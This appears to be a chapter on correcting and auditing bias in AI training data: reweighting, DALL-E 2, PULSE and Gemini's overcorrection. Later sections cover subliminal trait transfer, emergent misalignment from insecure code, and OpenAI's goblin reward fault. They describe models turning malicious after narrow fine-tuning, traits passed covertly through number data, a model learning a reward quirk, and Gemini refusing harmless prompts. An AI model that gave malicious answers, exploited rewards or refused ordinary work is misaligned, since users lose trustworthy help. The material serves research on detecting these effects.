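Resampling changes the mix by dropping or repeating examples. In the invented record of 1,000 applicants, the company hired 240 of 800 men (30%) and 20 of 200 women (10%). To bring the men's rate down to 10%, a developer would have to drop 178 of the 240 hired men. To bring the women's rate up to 30%, each of the 20 hired women would have to appear almost four times. Dropping records throws away information about successful applicants. Repeating them makes the model more likely to memorize those 20 women and, as a result, do badly on new ones.

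### Reweighting the 1,000 applicants

Reweighting keeps every record once but changes how much its error counts in training. A common choice of weight is

$$w=\frac{P(\text{group})\times P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group and label})}$$

The numerator is the share of records that a combination would have if group and label were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. This is the inverse of the ratio used in pointwise mutual information. For hired women, the ratio is 0.2 × 0.26 / 0.02 = 2.6.

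| | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired women | 20 | 2.60 | 52 |
| Rejected women | 180 | 0.82 | 148 |
| Hired men | 240 | 0.87 | 208 |
| Rejected men | 560 | 1.06 | 592 |

The weighted hiring rate is now 52 out of 200 for women and 208 out of 800 for men, or 26% for both.

In this example, reweighting also succeeds where deleting the gender column failed. The company hired 5 of the 50 applicants from the women's college. With the weights, those 50 count as 13 hired and 37 rejected, which is again 26%, so the name of the college no longer lowers the prediction. The five verbs that revealed gender also stop predicting hiring, because they were related to it only through gender. But the developer needs the gender column to calculate the weights, so a company that never recorded gender can't use this method.

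The weights are right only if men and women were equally likely to be suited to the job, which, as explained earlier, the record can't show. If 30% of each group was suited, 26% is slightly too low for both, but much closer to the truth for women than 10%. If only 10% of the women were suited and the company hired all of those, the weights overstate women's chances of being suited by a factor of 2.6.

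Reweighting also leaves every label unchanged. A woman who was suited to the job but whom the company rejected still counts as a rejection, only with a weight of 0.82. A model that sees the whole résumé will therefore still learn the managers' preferences among women.

Some researchers doubt that weighting training examples has much effect on very large models. A model with enough parameters can fit every example perfectly, and an error of zero stays zero whatever its weight. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reply that this matters less when a model is trained on billions of examples only a few times each and never fits them all. They still chose to drop examples rather than weight them, because earlier studies had found that dropping tends to work better.

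### The filter on DALL-E 2's training pictures

In 2022, OpenAI used reweighting to undo a skew it had introduced. Its image generator DALL-E 2 learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures, and the company wanted to remove the violent and sexual ones first. It set its filters to catch as many of these as possible, even if they also caught harmless pictures. According to OpenAI, the filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures did not break its rules.

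To see what the filters did, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. With the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the full data generated more men than women, while the copy trained on the filtered data generated almost only men. Both copies had the same settings, so this is good evidence that the filtering caused the change. OpenAI suggested that women may appear in sexualized pictures on the web more often than men, and that the filters themselves may have been biased.

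The company then counted words in the captions. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have gone from 50% to about 48% of their combined count. Such a small shift seems unlikely to explain why the CEOs were almost all men. Perhaps the filters removed far more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the generator exaggerated the shift. It is hard to say which, because OpenAI's post doesn't give the numbers of men and women in the CEO pictures.

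OpenAI explains its correction with cats and dogs. If a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting each dog twice restores the balance. For the real data, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full set or the filtered one, and used the weight

$$w=\frac{P(\text{full}\mid\text{picture})}{P(\text{filtered}\mid\text{picture})}$$

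A picture with an 80% probability of coming from the full set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. This method has an advantage over the hiring formula because nobody has to list the affected groups in advance. OpenAI kept the classifier weak because a strong one might just have learned the filter's rule.

After fine-tuning with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples where OpenAI had noticed bias. In the weighted captions, "woman" was 1% less frequent than before filtering, compared with 14% without the weights, and "man" was 1% more frequent. (The post lists the two words in the opposite order here, but the earlier figures show which is which.) These percentages describe the weighted data, not the pictures the model drew. OpenAI also aimed only to match the unfiltered model, which already drew more male CEOs than female ones. It said that correcting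 the original data was a harder problem, outside the scope of this work.

### Removing features and associations

Deleting a feature is easy, but the remaining features often act as proxies for it, as in the hiring example. A developer can check for this by training a second model to predict the deleted feature from the remaining ones. If its predictions are accurate, the first model can use the same proxies.

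Deleting a feature works better when the feature itself causes most of the harm. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) examined models that judge how urgently emergency patients need care. The researchers removed the sex field from one set of hospital records, rewrote the clinical notes in neutral language, and retrained the Mistral NeMo model. They compared it with the original on 38,216 cases and concluded that the explicit mentions of sex had contributed to the sex disparities. They did not repeat this with their French data and warn against assuming the same result there. A patient's sex can also be relevant to the diagnosis, so such a correction requires checking the errors separately for women and men.

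Another approach, counterfactual data augmentation, keeps the feature but breaks its link with another feature. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example of pairing "the guy programmed at his computer" with "the woman programmed at her computer". Training on both sentences exposes the model to programming equally often with each gender.

### What balancing achieved in trained models

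Alabdulmohsin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of skew that balancing should remove. One is a general lean, such as a model's tendency to say "man" rather than "woman" about pictures that give no evidence of either. The other is an association, which for a given occupation is

$$A=|P(\text{occupation}\mid\text{man})-P(\text{occupation}\mid\text{woman})|$$

With "hired" in place of an occupation, the table of applicants has an association of 20 points before reweighting and zero after it.

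The researchers trained each model on a billion captioned pictures, in up to three versions of the data: the original, a balanced version, and one that also unlinked gender from proxies such as "computer" and "briefcase". The proxies matter because a model might connect pilots with men even if the data show equal numbers of male and female pilots, since a cockpit looks like a machine and other pictures may show machines mostly with men.

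Balancing reduced both kinds of skew. Including the proxies further reduced the general lean but made the associations worse, probably because the balancing program could not satisfy so many conditions at once. The researchers then tried SigLIP, a newer design, with higher-quality data. They showed the model a picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The table gives the largest gap for any occupation, in percentage points.

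| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Faces (FairFace) | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Faces (UTKFace) | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| More everyday scenes (MIAP) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

A gap of 38.8 points means that the model chose one gender about 69% of the time and the other 31%. After balancing, the split was 65% to 35%. Balancing thus removed between 12% and 28% of the worst gap, although it was meant to remove the link from the data entirely. Some of the remaining gap may come from links the researchers missed, because they had to infer gender and occupation from the pictures and captions. They concluded that balancing helps but is not enough by itself.

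Balancing also removed about 10% of the examples and reduced the number of pictures with people in them. It made the early models better at classifying objects but worse at matching pictures with captions, a task in which people appear more often. With SigLIP and the better data, both abilities improved slightly.

The researchers also fine-tuned some models by switching them from the original data to balanced data for only the last 10% of training. This corrected much of the general lean. The associations changed gradually, and the change depended on the total time spent on balanced data, regardless of whether that data came first or last. A fine-tuned model could therefore produce equal numbers of men and women overall while still matching pilots with men, so an auditor should check each occupation. Developers still use fine-tuning because, as *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image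 Models* points out, retraining a whole image generator often costs too much.

### Retraining on rewritten text

The best evidence about cause comes from experiments that change one property of the training data and then train again. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo 2, a language model whose developers publish its training text and saved versions from different stages of training. They asked the model which person the pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." It was often right only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype.

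The researchers picked out the professions for which this happened. In the next stretch of training text, they found every document that mentioned one of these professions and changed the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender. They then trained one copy of a saved version of the model on the changed text and another copy on the original text, in the same order. The gap between stereotypical and other sentences was smaller after training on the changed text, for two model sizes and for both mostly male and mostly female professions.

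This shows that the pronouns are one cause of the bias, though Nadkarni and colleagues stress that there are others. The experiment covered short stretches early in training, 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, so the effect might fade later. It also reversed the stereotypes in that text instead of balancing them, a stronger change than a developer would normally want.

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small language models from scratch on about 100 million words. Each training run took about 30 hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 500 for BERT, a standard model from 2018. Words for men were twice as common in the training text as words for women. When the researchers added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained such a word, the text became 59% longer and the model's bias no longer grew during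 training.

A longer text might have had this effect by itself, so they also trained a model with the same number of randomly chosen sentences repeated. Its language ability suffered about as much at first, but its bias fell only a little. The control matters because better language models also tended to score higher on bias, with a correlation of 0.75 among 16 standard models, so a change that merely makes a model worse could look like a successful correction.

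Trhlik and colleagues also tried removing toxic and hateful sentences, which made up about 3.4% of the text. This clearly reduced bias and slightly lowered language ability. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered ability just as much but didn't reduce bias as much. Having another language model rewrite the toxic sentences helped surprisingly little, perhaps because it introduced that model's own biases.

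The tests measured whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to its opposite, and the results only weakly predict how the model behaves in real applications. The tests also would not detect a side effect that audits have found in web filters, which discard harmless text about vulnerable groups along with toxic text. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using small models to find promising corrections, which developers should then test on larger models.

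### Gemini and the rewriting of prompts

A company can also change the prompt instead of the model. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a change to DALL-E 2 that applied when a prompt, such as "firefighter", described a person without giving a race or gender. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. The AI Incident Database lists a New Scientist report that the system seemed to be adding "black" or "female" to some prompts.

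Rewriting prompts is fast and requires no access to the model's parameters. But *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* calls it a superficial patch, because the model's associations remain and reappear whenever a prompt gets through unchanged. It can also overcorrect. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that OpenAI's generator showed women in 78% of its pictures of CEOs, while the other three models showed men in 98% or more. OpenAI's result is closer to an even split, but it is skewed in the opposite direction. A deliberate correction may explain this, though it is impossible to tell from the pictures which part of the system was responsible.

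Google's Gemini became the best-known example of overcorrection in February 2024, when it drew historical figures with implausible ethnic diversity. Google stopped it from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a senior vice president at Google explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity.

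Raghavan gave two reasons for the failure. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as particular historical settings. The model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan did not say in the post whether the tuning changed the model's parameters or the instructions that accompany a prompt, but Google attributed the failure to a correction made for the app rather than to the training pictures of Imagen 2, the underlying model.

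### The dispute over PULSE

In June 2020, users of PULSE, a program that generates sharp faces from blurry pictures, found that it turned a pixelated Barack Obama into a White man. VentureBeat reported that it did the same to Muhammad Ali and gave Asian women White features. The program relied on a network trained mainly on pictures of White people. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased" and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

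Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that dataset bias alone doesn't explain the harms. According to The Gradient, which collected the posts, LeCun answered that his remark was about this particular case. He still considered data the main source of bias in modern systems, because networks now learn their own features instead of using ones designed by hand. He thought the most efficient remedy was to make categories equally frequent during training. But he also listed the features, the design of the model, the training objective, and how people use the system as causes of bias.

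The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about which cause matters most and who is responsible. Critics said that blaming the data excuses designers too easily. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, another researcher, argued that a system trained on the whole American population would still make almost everyone look White if it minimized the average error. PULSE's developers blamed the training data. After they trained it on a more diverse set, its accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90%, according to *Image Resolution in Black and White* (2020). That supports LeCun's advice, though the new version still got race wrong in 10% to 21% of cases.

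Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”*, called it a "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects its data. According to *Bias in the Machine?* (2026), Hooker argues that correcting the data requires knowing in advance which attributes cause harm and having them fully labeled, which rarely happens. Developers' choices also affect rare groups. Hooker gives the example of how long to train, which matters because models tend to fit the majority first. Another choice is whether to use differential privacy, which limits how much the model can learn from any single example.

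In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) tested how shrinking a model changes its errors when the data stay the same. They trained a network to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, using a training set in which blond men made up just 0.85% of the examples. They then removed 95% of the network's parameters, as developers do to make a model fit on a phone. Overall accuracy fell only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but the rate at which the network wrongly called men blond rose by about half, from 0.93% to 1.4%, while the rate for women rose by 6%.

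In the full results, the total error rose by about a quarter for both men and women, but the share of blond people whom the network missed rose more for women. The clearest difference was between older men, whose total error rose by 49%, and younger men, whose error rose by 8%. So the choice of model can change how errors are distributed across groups, but which group appears worst affected depends on the measure.

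Experiments since the dispute partly support both sides. Changing only the pronouns in OLMo 2's training text changed its bias, so data are a cause. But balanced data left most of SigLIP's largest associations in place. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) found that speech translation models trained on mostly masculine examples did not simply give each word the gender it had most often in the training data. A skew often begins in the data, but that is a poor guide to whether changing the data will be enough to remove it.

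### Testing the corrected model

The retest should use the same measure that found the skew, and the acceptable difference from the target should be set in advance. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* reports that most audits of image generators set a target but no limit on how far a model may miss it. Suppose a company wants 40% of its generated engineers to be women and will accept a difference of 5 points. To pass, the measured share and its full margin of error must fall between 35% and 45%. With 369 pictures, the margin is 5 points, so a measured share of exactly 40% would only just pass. With about 2,300 pictures, the margin is 2 points, and any measured share between 37% and 43% would pass.

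A correction should be tested on new data, because it may work unusually well on the examples that the developer used to build it. *Strike a POSE* (2026), which studies how image generators depict men and women at work, uses four separate sets of seeds, the numbers that determine a picture's starting noise. The researchers used one set to find the stereotypes, another to make comparison pictures without an occupation, and a third to set the strength of the correction. They reported results only from the fourth set, which gave 1,000 new pairs of pictures per generator.

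If the correction involved training, one run may not be enough to check the result. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated the same training on the same data, so they compared averages over several runs.

The developer should also compare accuracy for each group before and after the correction, since an overall figure can hide a change like the one for older men. But accuracy is misleading if the labels are biased. If a hiring model starts to recommend qualified women whom the managers rejected, its accuracy measured against their old decisions will fall. The company then needs better labels from outside its hiring records.

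Checking the result with a second measure that played no part in the correction is also useful. Trhlik and colleagues warn that many corrections to finished language models hide a bias from simple tests without removing it.

Finally, the retest should include tasks that the correction was not meant to change. For an image generator, these include prompts that specify a person's race or a historical setting, and harmless prompts that the model used to accept. A retest of Gemini that used only prompts like "someone walking a dog" could have shown a suitable range of people and missed the errors that led Google to pause the feature.

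## What a data audit cannot show

An auditor can have the complete training set, with every label correct, and still not know what a model will learn from it. The table of 1,000 applicants was ambiguous because two different hiring histories could have produced it, but more facts about the applicants would have shown which one did. Sometimes no fact about individual examples would help. The examples may carry a pattern that people can't see, or the skew may come from how the developer rewarded and trained the model.

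### Numbers from a model told to love owls

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model, the teacher, a standing instruction to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. After removing every answer that referred to the trait, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers alone. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model.

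The effect has held up in an independent test. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) had each teacher model write 30,000 answers, rejected any that weren't correctly formatted, and trained each student model on 10,000 of the rest. The biggest effects involved politicians. When the teacher was told to love Donald Trump, a Qwen2.5 student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for a control student whose teacher had no such instruction.

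The researchers also looked for the trait in the data by training a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's numbers from control numbers. Given one sequence of each kind, it would pick the right one only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Counting the numbers wouldn't help either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling them within each answer destroys the effect, and shuffling leaves every count unchanged.

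The effect does not appear in every model or for every trait. Ministral 8B showed almost none, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favored, as happened with elephants and tigers.

Ordinary sentences can also pass a trait from a teacher model to a student model trained on them. Gisler and colleagues had teacher models paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes and software updates, and used another model to reject any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students of a teacher with a preference for dolphins chose dolphins 19 points more often than students of a neutral teacher. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the difference was still 18 points. The effect was not significant for owls, the original example.

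### Why teacher and student need the same starting point

Subliminal learning is strongest when the teacher and the student start from the same base model, and Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for this. Their argument treats the teacher as a copy of the base model whose parameters have moved slightly, by Δ<sub>T</sub>. If the student takes one small training step toward the teacher's answers, measured by squared error, its own parameters move by

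$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T$$

where η is the step size and *J* records how strongly each output on the training prompts responds to each parameter. The overlap between the two movements is then

$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

So the student's first step can't lead away from the teacher, and it leads toward the teacher if the trait changed the number sequences at all. The formula doesn't require the prompts to be related to owls. A student that started from a different model would have a different *J*, and imitating the same numbers could move it in an unrelated direction.

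The proof applies only near the shared starting point, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that later steps keep the same direction. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The teacher learned the digits normally. The student saw only random noise and learned to copy the teacher's three extra outputs, which don't stand for any digit. It still recognized 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% by chance.

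On 78% of the training steps, copying the extra outputs also pushed the student toward recognizing digits. The push was tiny, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. When the researchers subtracted this push from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student still copied the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the small pushes cause the effect, at least in a network of this size.

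*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation for language models. An instruction to love cats shifts a model's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and a student trained on the numbers the model then generates learns a similar shift. Blank and colleagues could predict which of 16 animal preferences would transfer by adding the shift to an untrained model. Subliminal learning failed for the four animals where adding the shift had no effect. The direction that stands for "cat" also differs between models, which would explain why the numbers rarely pass the preference to a different model.

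### 3% or 87% from the same numbers

Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model and training a small add-on. The add-on's rank limits the number of independent directions in which it can change the model. Nief, Fu and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026) that the effect peaked at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. They concluded that it was a fragile by-product of LoRA.

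*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. The earlier comparison used one learning rate (the size of the training steps) for every rank, which was too small for the lowest ranks. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the strongest effect. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a model with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a model with all its parameters trained on the same sequences. With 500,000 sequences, full training also transferred the preference strongly, so the transfer doesn't require LoRA.

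An auditor who knows only the dataset can't say whether it is safe. Feng and colleagues recommend that audits of model-written data consider how a developer will train on the data.

An output audit could also miss most of a bias if it leaves out the system prompt (the standing instruction before each conversation) used in training. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model, with its usual system prompt, on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. When tested with the same prompt, the trained model named the wolf in up to 50% of its answers. With an empty prompt, it did so in at most about 13%, compared with 9% before training.

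The evidence on prevention is mixed. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that keeping the student close to the original model early in training greatly reduces the transfer. When Kitkana and Arora tried this on their digit network, accuracy fell only from 55% to 49%. Feng and colleagues found that other ways of limiting how much the student changes, including penalties on large parameter updates, made the transfer stronger. A method that works in one setup evidently has to be tested again in another.

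Subliminal learning can also affect pictures. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student models on numbers from a teacher model, then used the students as the text encoder of an otherwise unchanged image generator. For the prompt "My favorite cute creature", a student of a cat-loving teacher raised the share of pictures showing cats by 8.9 percentage points. Students with a preferred color or art style had almost no effect. Students of a teacher told to hate cats also increased the number of cats, so the students had mainly learned the topic rather than the attitude. An audit of only the generator's captioned pictures could not find the cause, because it lies in the numbers used to train the text encoder.

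### Insecure code and unpopular music

Training examples can also have an effect together that none of them suggests alone. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this effect and also caused it by training on wrong advice about a single subject, such as health or car maintenance.

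A competent reviewer would notice insecure code in a dataset, but might not predict how training on it would change a model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts surveyed in advance failed to foresee the broad misalignment that results. The effect also depends on how the code is presented. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), most of the effect disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. A scan for security flaws would have given the same result for both datasets.

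Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples that most reviewers would pass. In each one, a user asked an open question about taste, and the answer favored something generally unpopular, such as an unfashionable kind of music. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on Betley and colleagues' test questions. The unpopularity mattered, since training on popular tastes expressed with the same force had a notably smaller effect.

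A commenter on Woodruff's post asked whether the model had become malicious or just learned to say unpopular things, since malicious answers are also unpopular. The published comparison doesn't fully separate these explanations. Either way, a data auditor faces the same problem, because the model gave harmful answers after training on a dataset that contained none.

The broad effects may be less mysterious than they first seemed. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activations to measure how close each test question was to the training examples. After fine-tuning, models gave more malicious answers to the closer questions. The correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the examples while keeping their content, for instance by rewriting medical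 advice as code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

An auditor with access to the original model could predict roughly which questions are at risk, but only if someone already suspects the dataset. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) also found that the strength of a trait on the subject of the training data often predicts its strength on other subjects.

### OpenAI's goblins

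In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words. Use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time. With GPT-5.4, in early 2026, mentions of the creatures became much more common, and the company looked for the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes what each part of the investigation found.

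| What OpenAI examined | Finding |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers, by personality | "Nerdy", an optional personality, gave 2.5% of the answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin" |
| Rewards for answers to the same task | The reward for the Nerdy personality favored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets examined |
| Mentions during training, with and without the Nerdy instruction | Both rose by nearly the same proportion |
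| Fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 | Many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", and odd uses of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons |

From the first row, we can calculate that "goblin" appeared about 78 times as often per answer under the Nerdy personality as elsewhere. This suggested that the personality was involved, but didn't show whether the cause was a fault in training or the personality's instruction. The instruction asked for playful language, which might have been enough on its own to produce goblins.

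In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a task, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward comparison revealed the fault, which was that answers containing a creature usually scored higher for sounding nerdy. Nobody had intended this, and no one could have found it by reading the prompts, because the model wrote the answers during training and the preference was in the scoring.

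A search of the fine-tuning data could find the word "goblin" but couldn't show why the model had a habit of using it. OpenAI uses some of a model's answers as training examples for later stages, so the word's presence in those data could be a cause of the habit, a result of it, or both. The search did show how the habit might continue after the reward was gone. It also showed that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a simple ban on animal words would have blocked legitimate uses too.

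This kind of loop can start from a very rare feature of the data. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and that the reward makes such answers twice as likely as others to enter the next round of training. The odds of a goblin then double each round, so about 0.8% of answers mention one after three rounds and about half do after ten. An auditor who read 1,000 answers from the first round would find about one goblin and have no reason to object.

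OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction for Codex, its coding tool, to avoid mentioning goblins and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

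The link from the reward to the Nerdy answers is convincing. The spread to other answers is less certain, because OpenAI inferred it from two rates that rose together and doesn't describe a training run without the reward. The same kind of fault could do more damage if it produced a habit less noticeable than the goblins. People would probably miss a slightly warmer tone toward some users, for example. Picture generators have a similar weakness, since the reward models described earlier gave higher scores to pictures of White people.

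### Training on generated data

Models increasingly train on text from other models, so a tendency could grow with each generation. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models traits such as flattery or superstitious optimism and training each new model on its predecessor's output. The traits mostly stayed constant or faded. When the models learned from generated documents, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials, and these exceptions were sensitive to small changes. In one setup, superstitious optimism grew with 24 starting examples but almost vanished with 26.

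Roe and colleagues found reliable growth only when they kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers to those of the original model. When they restarted from the original model each time, the growth mostly disappeared. These results are consistent with OpenAI's goblins, which also involved a preference that training repeatedly rewarded, though Roe and colleagues used far smaller models.

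Rare cases can disappear even if nobody prefers anything. Suppose that 0.1% of the examples show some rare case, that each model reproduces its training data in perfect proportion, and that each new model learns from 1,000 samples of the previous one's output. The chance that the first 1,000 samples contain no rare case is

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 37\%$$

When each model is trained on data generated by the previous one, rare cases can disappear. If a case appears once in the original dataset, and each model generates a new dataset of the same size by sampling at the frequencies it was trained on, the chance that the case is gone after ten generations is about 84%. Once it is gone, no later model trained this way can bring it back. A case that makes up half of the data would hardly be affected. Researchers call this loss model collapse, and adding real examples in each generation counteracts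 it. An auditor who has only the last dataset can't see that anything is missing, and needs an earlier version or an outside reference for comparison.

### The same number of errors for different people

Two models trained on identical data can harm different people. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two versions of a hiring model can have the same average error but wrongly reject different applicants. An audit of the training data cannot show which applicants those will be.

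| | Errors among 900 men | Errors among 100 women | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 45 (5%) | 5 (5%) | 50 |
| Second run | 35 (3.9%) | 15 (15%) | 50 |

Both versions are right 95% of the time, and a data audit would give the same result for both, but the second makes three times as many errors about women. Even two versions with equal error rates for every group could disagree about up to 100 of the 1,000 applicants, if each version made its 50 errors about different people.

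Chance can greatly affect how well a model performs. Over 100 runs with different random numbers, Kitkana and Arora's student models recognized from 26% to 76% of the digits. The noise pictures and the split of the training data also changed between runs, so the starting parameters don't account for the whole range. An experiment on digits also can't show whether chance favors one group of people over another. To find that out, a developer has to train several versions of a model and compare the error rates for each group.

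A dataset's effect also depends on the model trained on it. When researchers removed most of the parameters from the network that recognized blond hair, its errors shifted toward older men. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on the same sets of harmful advice. The medical set produced misaligned answers 20.7% of the time in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and 35.0% in a Gemma model with 27 billion. For a smaller Gemma model, the medical set was clearly worse than the legal one (27.5% against 16.7%), while for a Llama model the two were about equal. The models differ in more than size, and each figure comes from one training run with 240 answers. But a dataset evidently has no fixed level of risk that an auditor could measure once for all models.

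### Tracing an output to its examples

An auditor who has found a bad output can try to work backward to the examples that caused it. The most direct test is to remove some examples, train again, and see whether the output changes. This is accurate but slow. The small language models mentioned earlier each took about 30 hours to train, so testing 100 sources one at a time would take 125 days on one graphics processor, and repeating each run to allow for chance would take several times as long. The test can also miss a cause, because if either of two sources is enough to produce the output, removing just one of them changes nothing.

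Attribution methods estimate the answer without retraining. A common approach compares two gradients, one for the output and one for a training example:

$$\text{score}_i=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\text{output})\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\text{example}_i)$$

A high score means that a training step on the example would also have made the output more likely. Scoring works best when a few examples have a strong influence. It would work poorly for subliminal learning, where the digit experiment suggests that the effect comes from hundreds of updates, each almost unrelated to the trait.

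Vetter and colleagues identified internal features that made models give misaligned answers, then searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. They used a public collection because the models' own training data are closed. The search found stories about villains and domination, but fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same content did. A document can therefore match a behavior closely without being enough to cause it. The fit between LAION-400M and Stable Diffusion likewise showed a resemblance without establishing a cause.

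Hidden instructions are easier to recover. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) reason in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that the instruction behind a set of number sequences should also be the one that best predicts them. To find that instruction, their method, SALVE, first adjusts a string of numbers that stands in for it. SALVE then has the model put this string into words and keeps the wordings that predict the data best. The recovered text named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven common search methods never named it.

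The second stage takes little computation compared with training a large model. At the default settings, it tries 768 wordings on 256 examples each, or about 200,000 short calculations. SALVE also found the trait in some datasets where the student did not pick it up from the usual training but did from a different form of training, so it gives better warning than training a single student. But SALVE needs a base model. It has also mostly been used on data that one instructed model wrote or that researchers selected for one trait, whereas a web crawl has millions of authors and no single instruction to recover.

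### Looking inside the model

Some tests don't need the training data. Amjith and colleagues compared each student's parameters with those of the original model and translated the difference into words. This identified the trait of nearly every student, including traits that never appeared in its pictures. An auditor needs both sets of parameters, so the method can't be used on most closed models.

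Wang and colleagues looked for warning signs in GPT-4o's activations. They split the activations into 2.1 million features, tested the 1,000 that had risen most in misaligned models, and found ten that strongly controlled misaligned behavior. One of them, which responds to speech by morally dubious characters, distinguished every misaligned model they examined from the others.

This feature also gave an early warning. It rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the ordinary tests detected no misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Once the researchers knew about the damage, it was easy to repair, since about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all of the misaligned answers.

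The search was much easier because the researchers knew what kind of behavior they were looking for. Features found in one model may also be misleading in another. Li, Dai and colleagues found an internal direction for misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. When they removed that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

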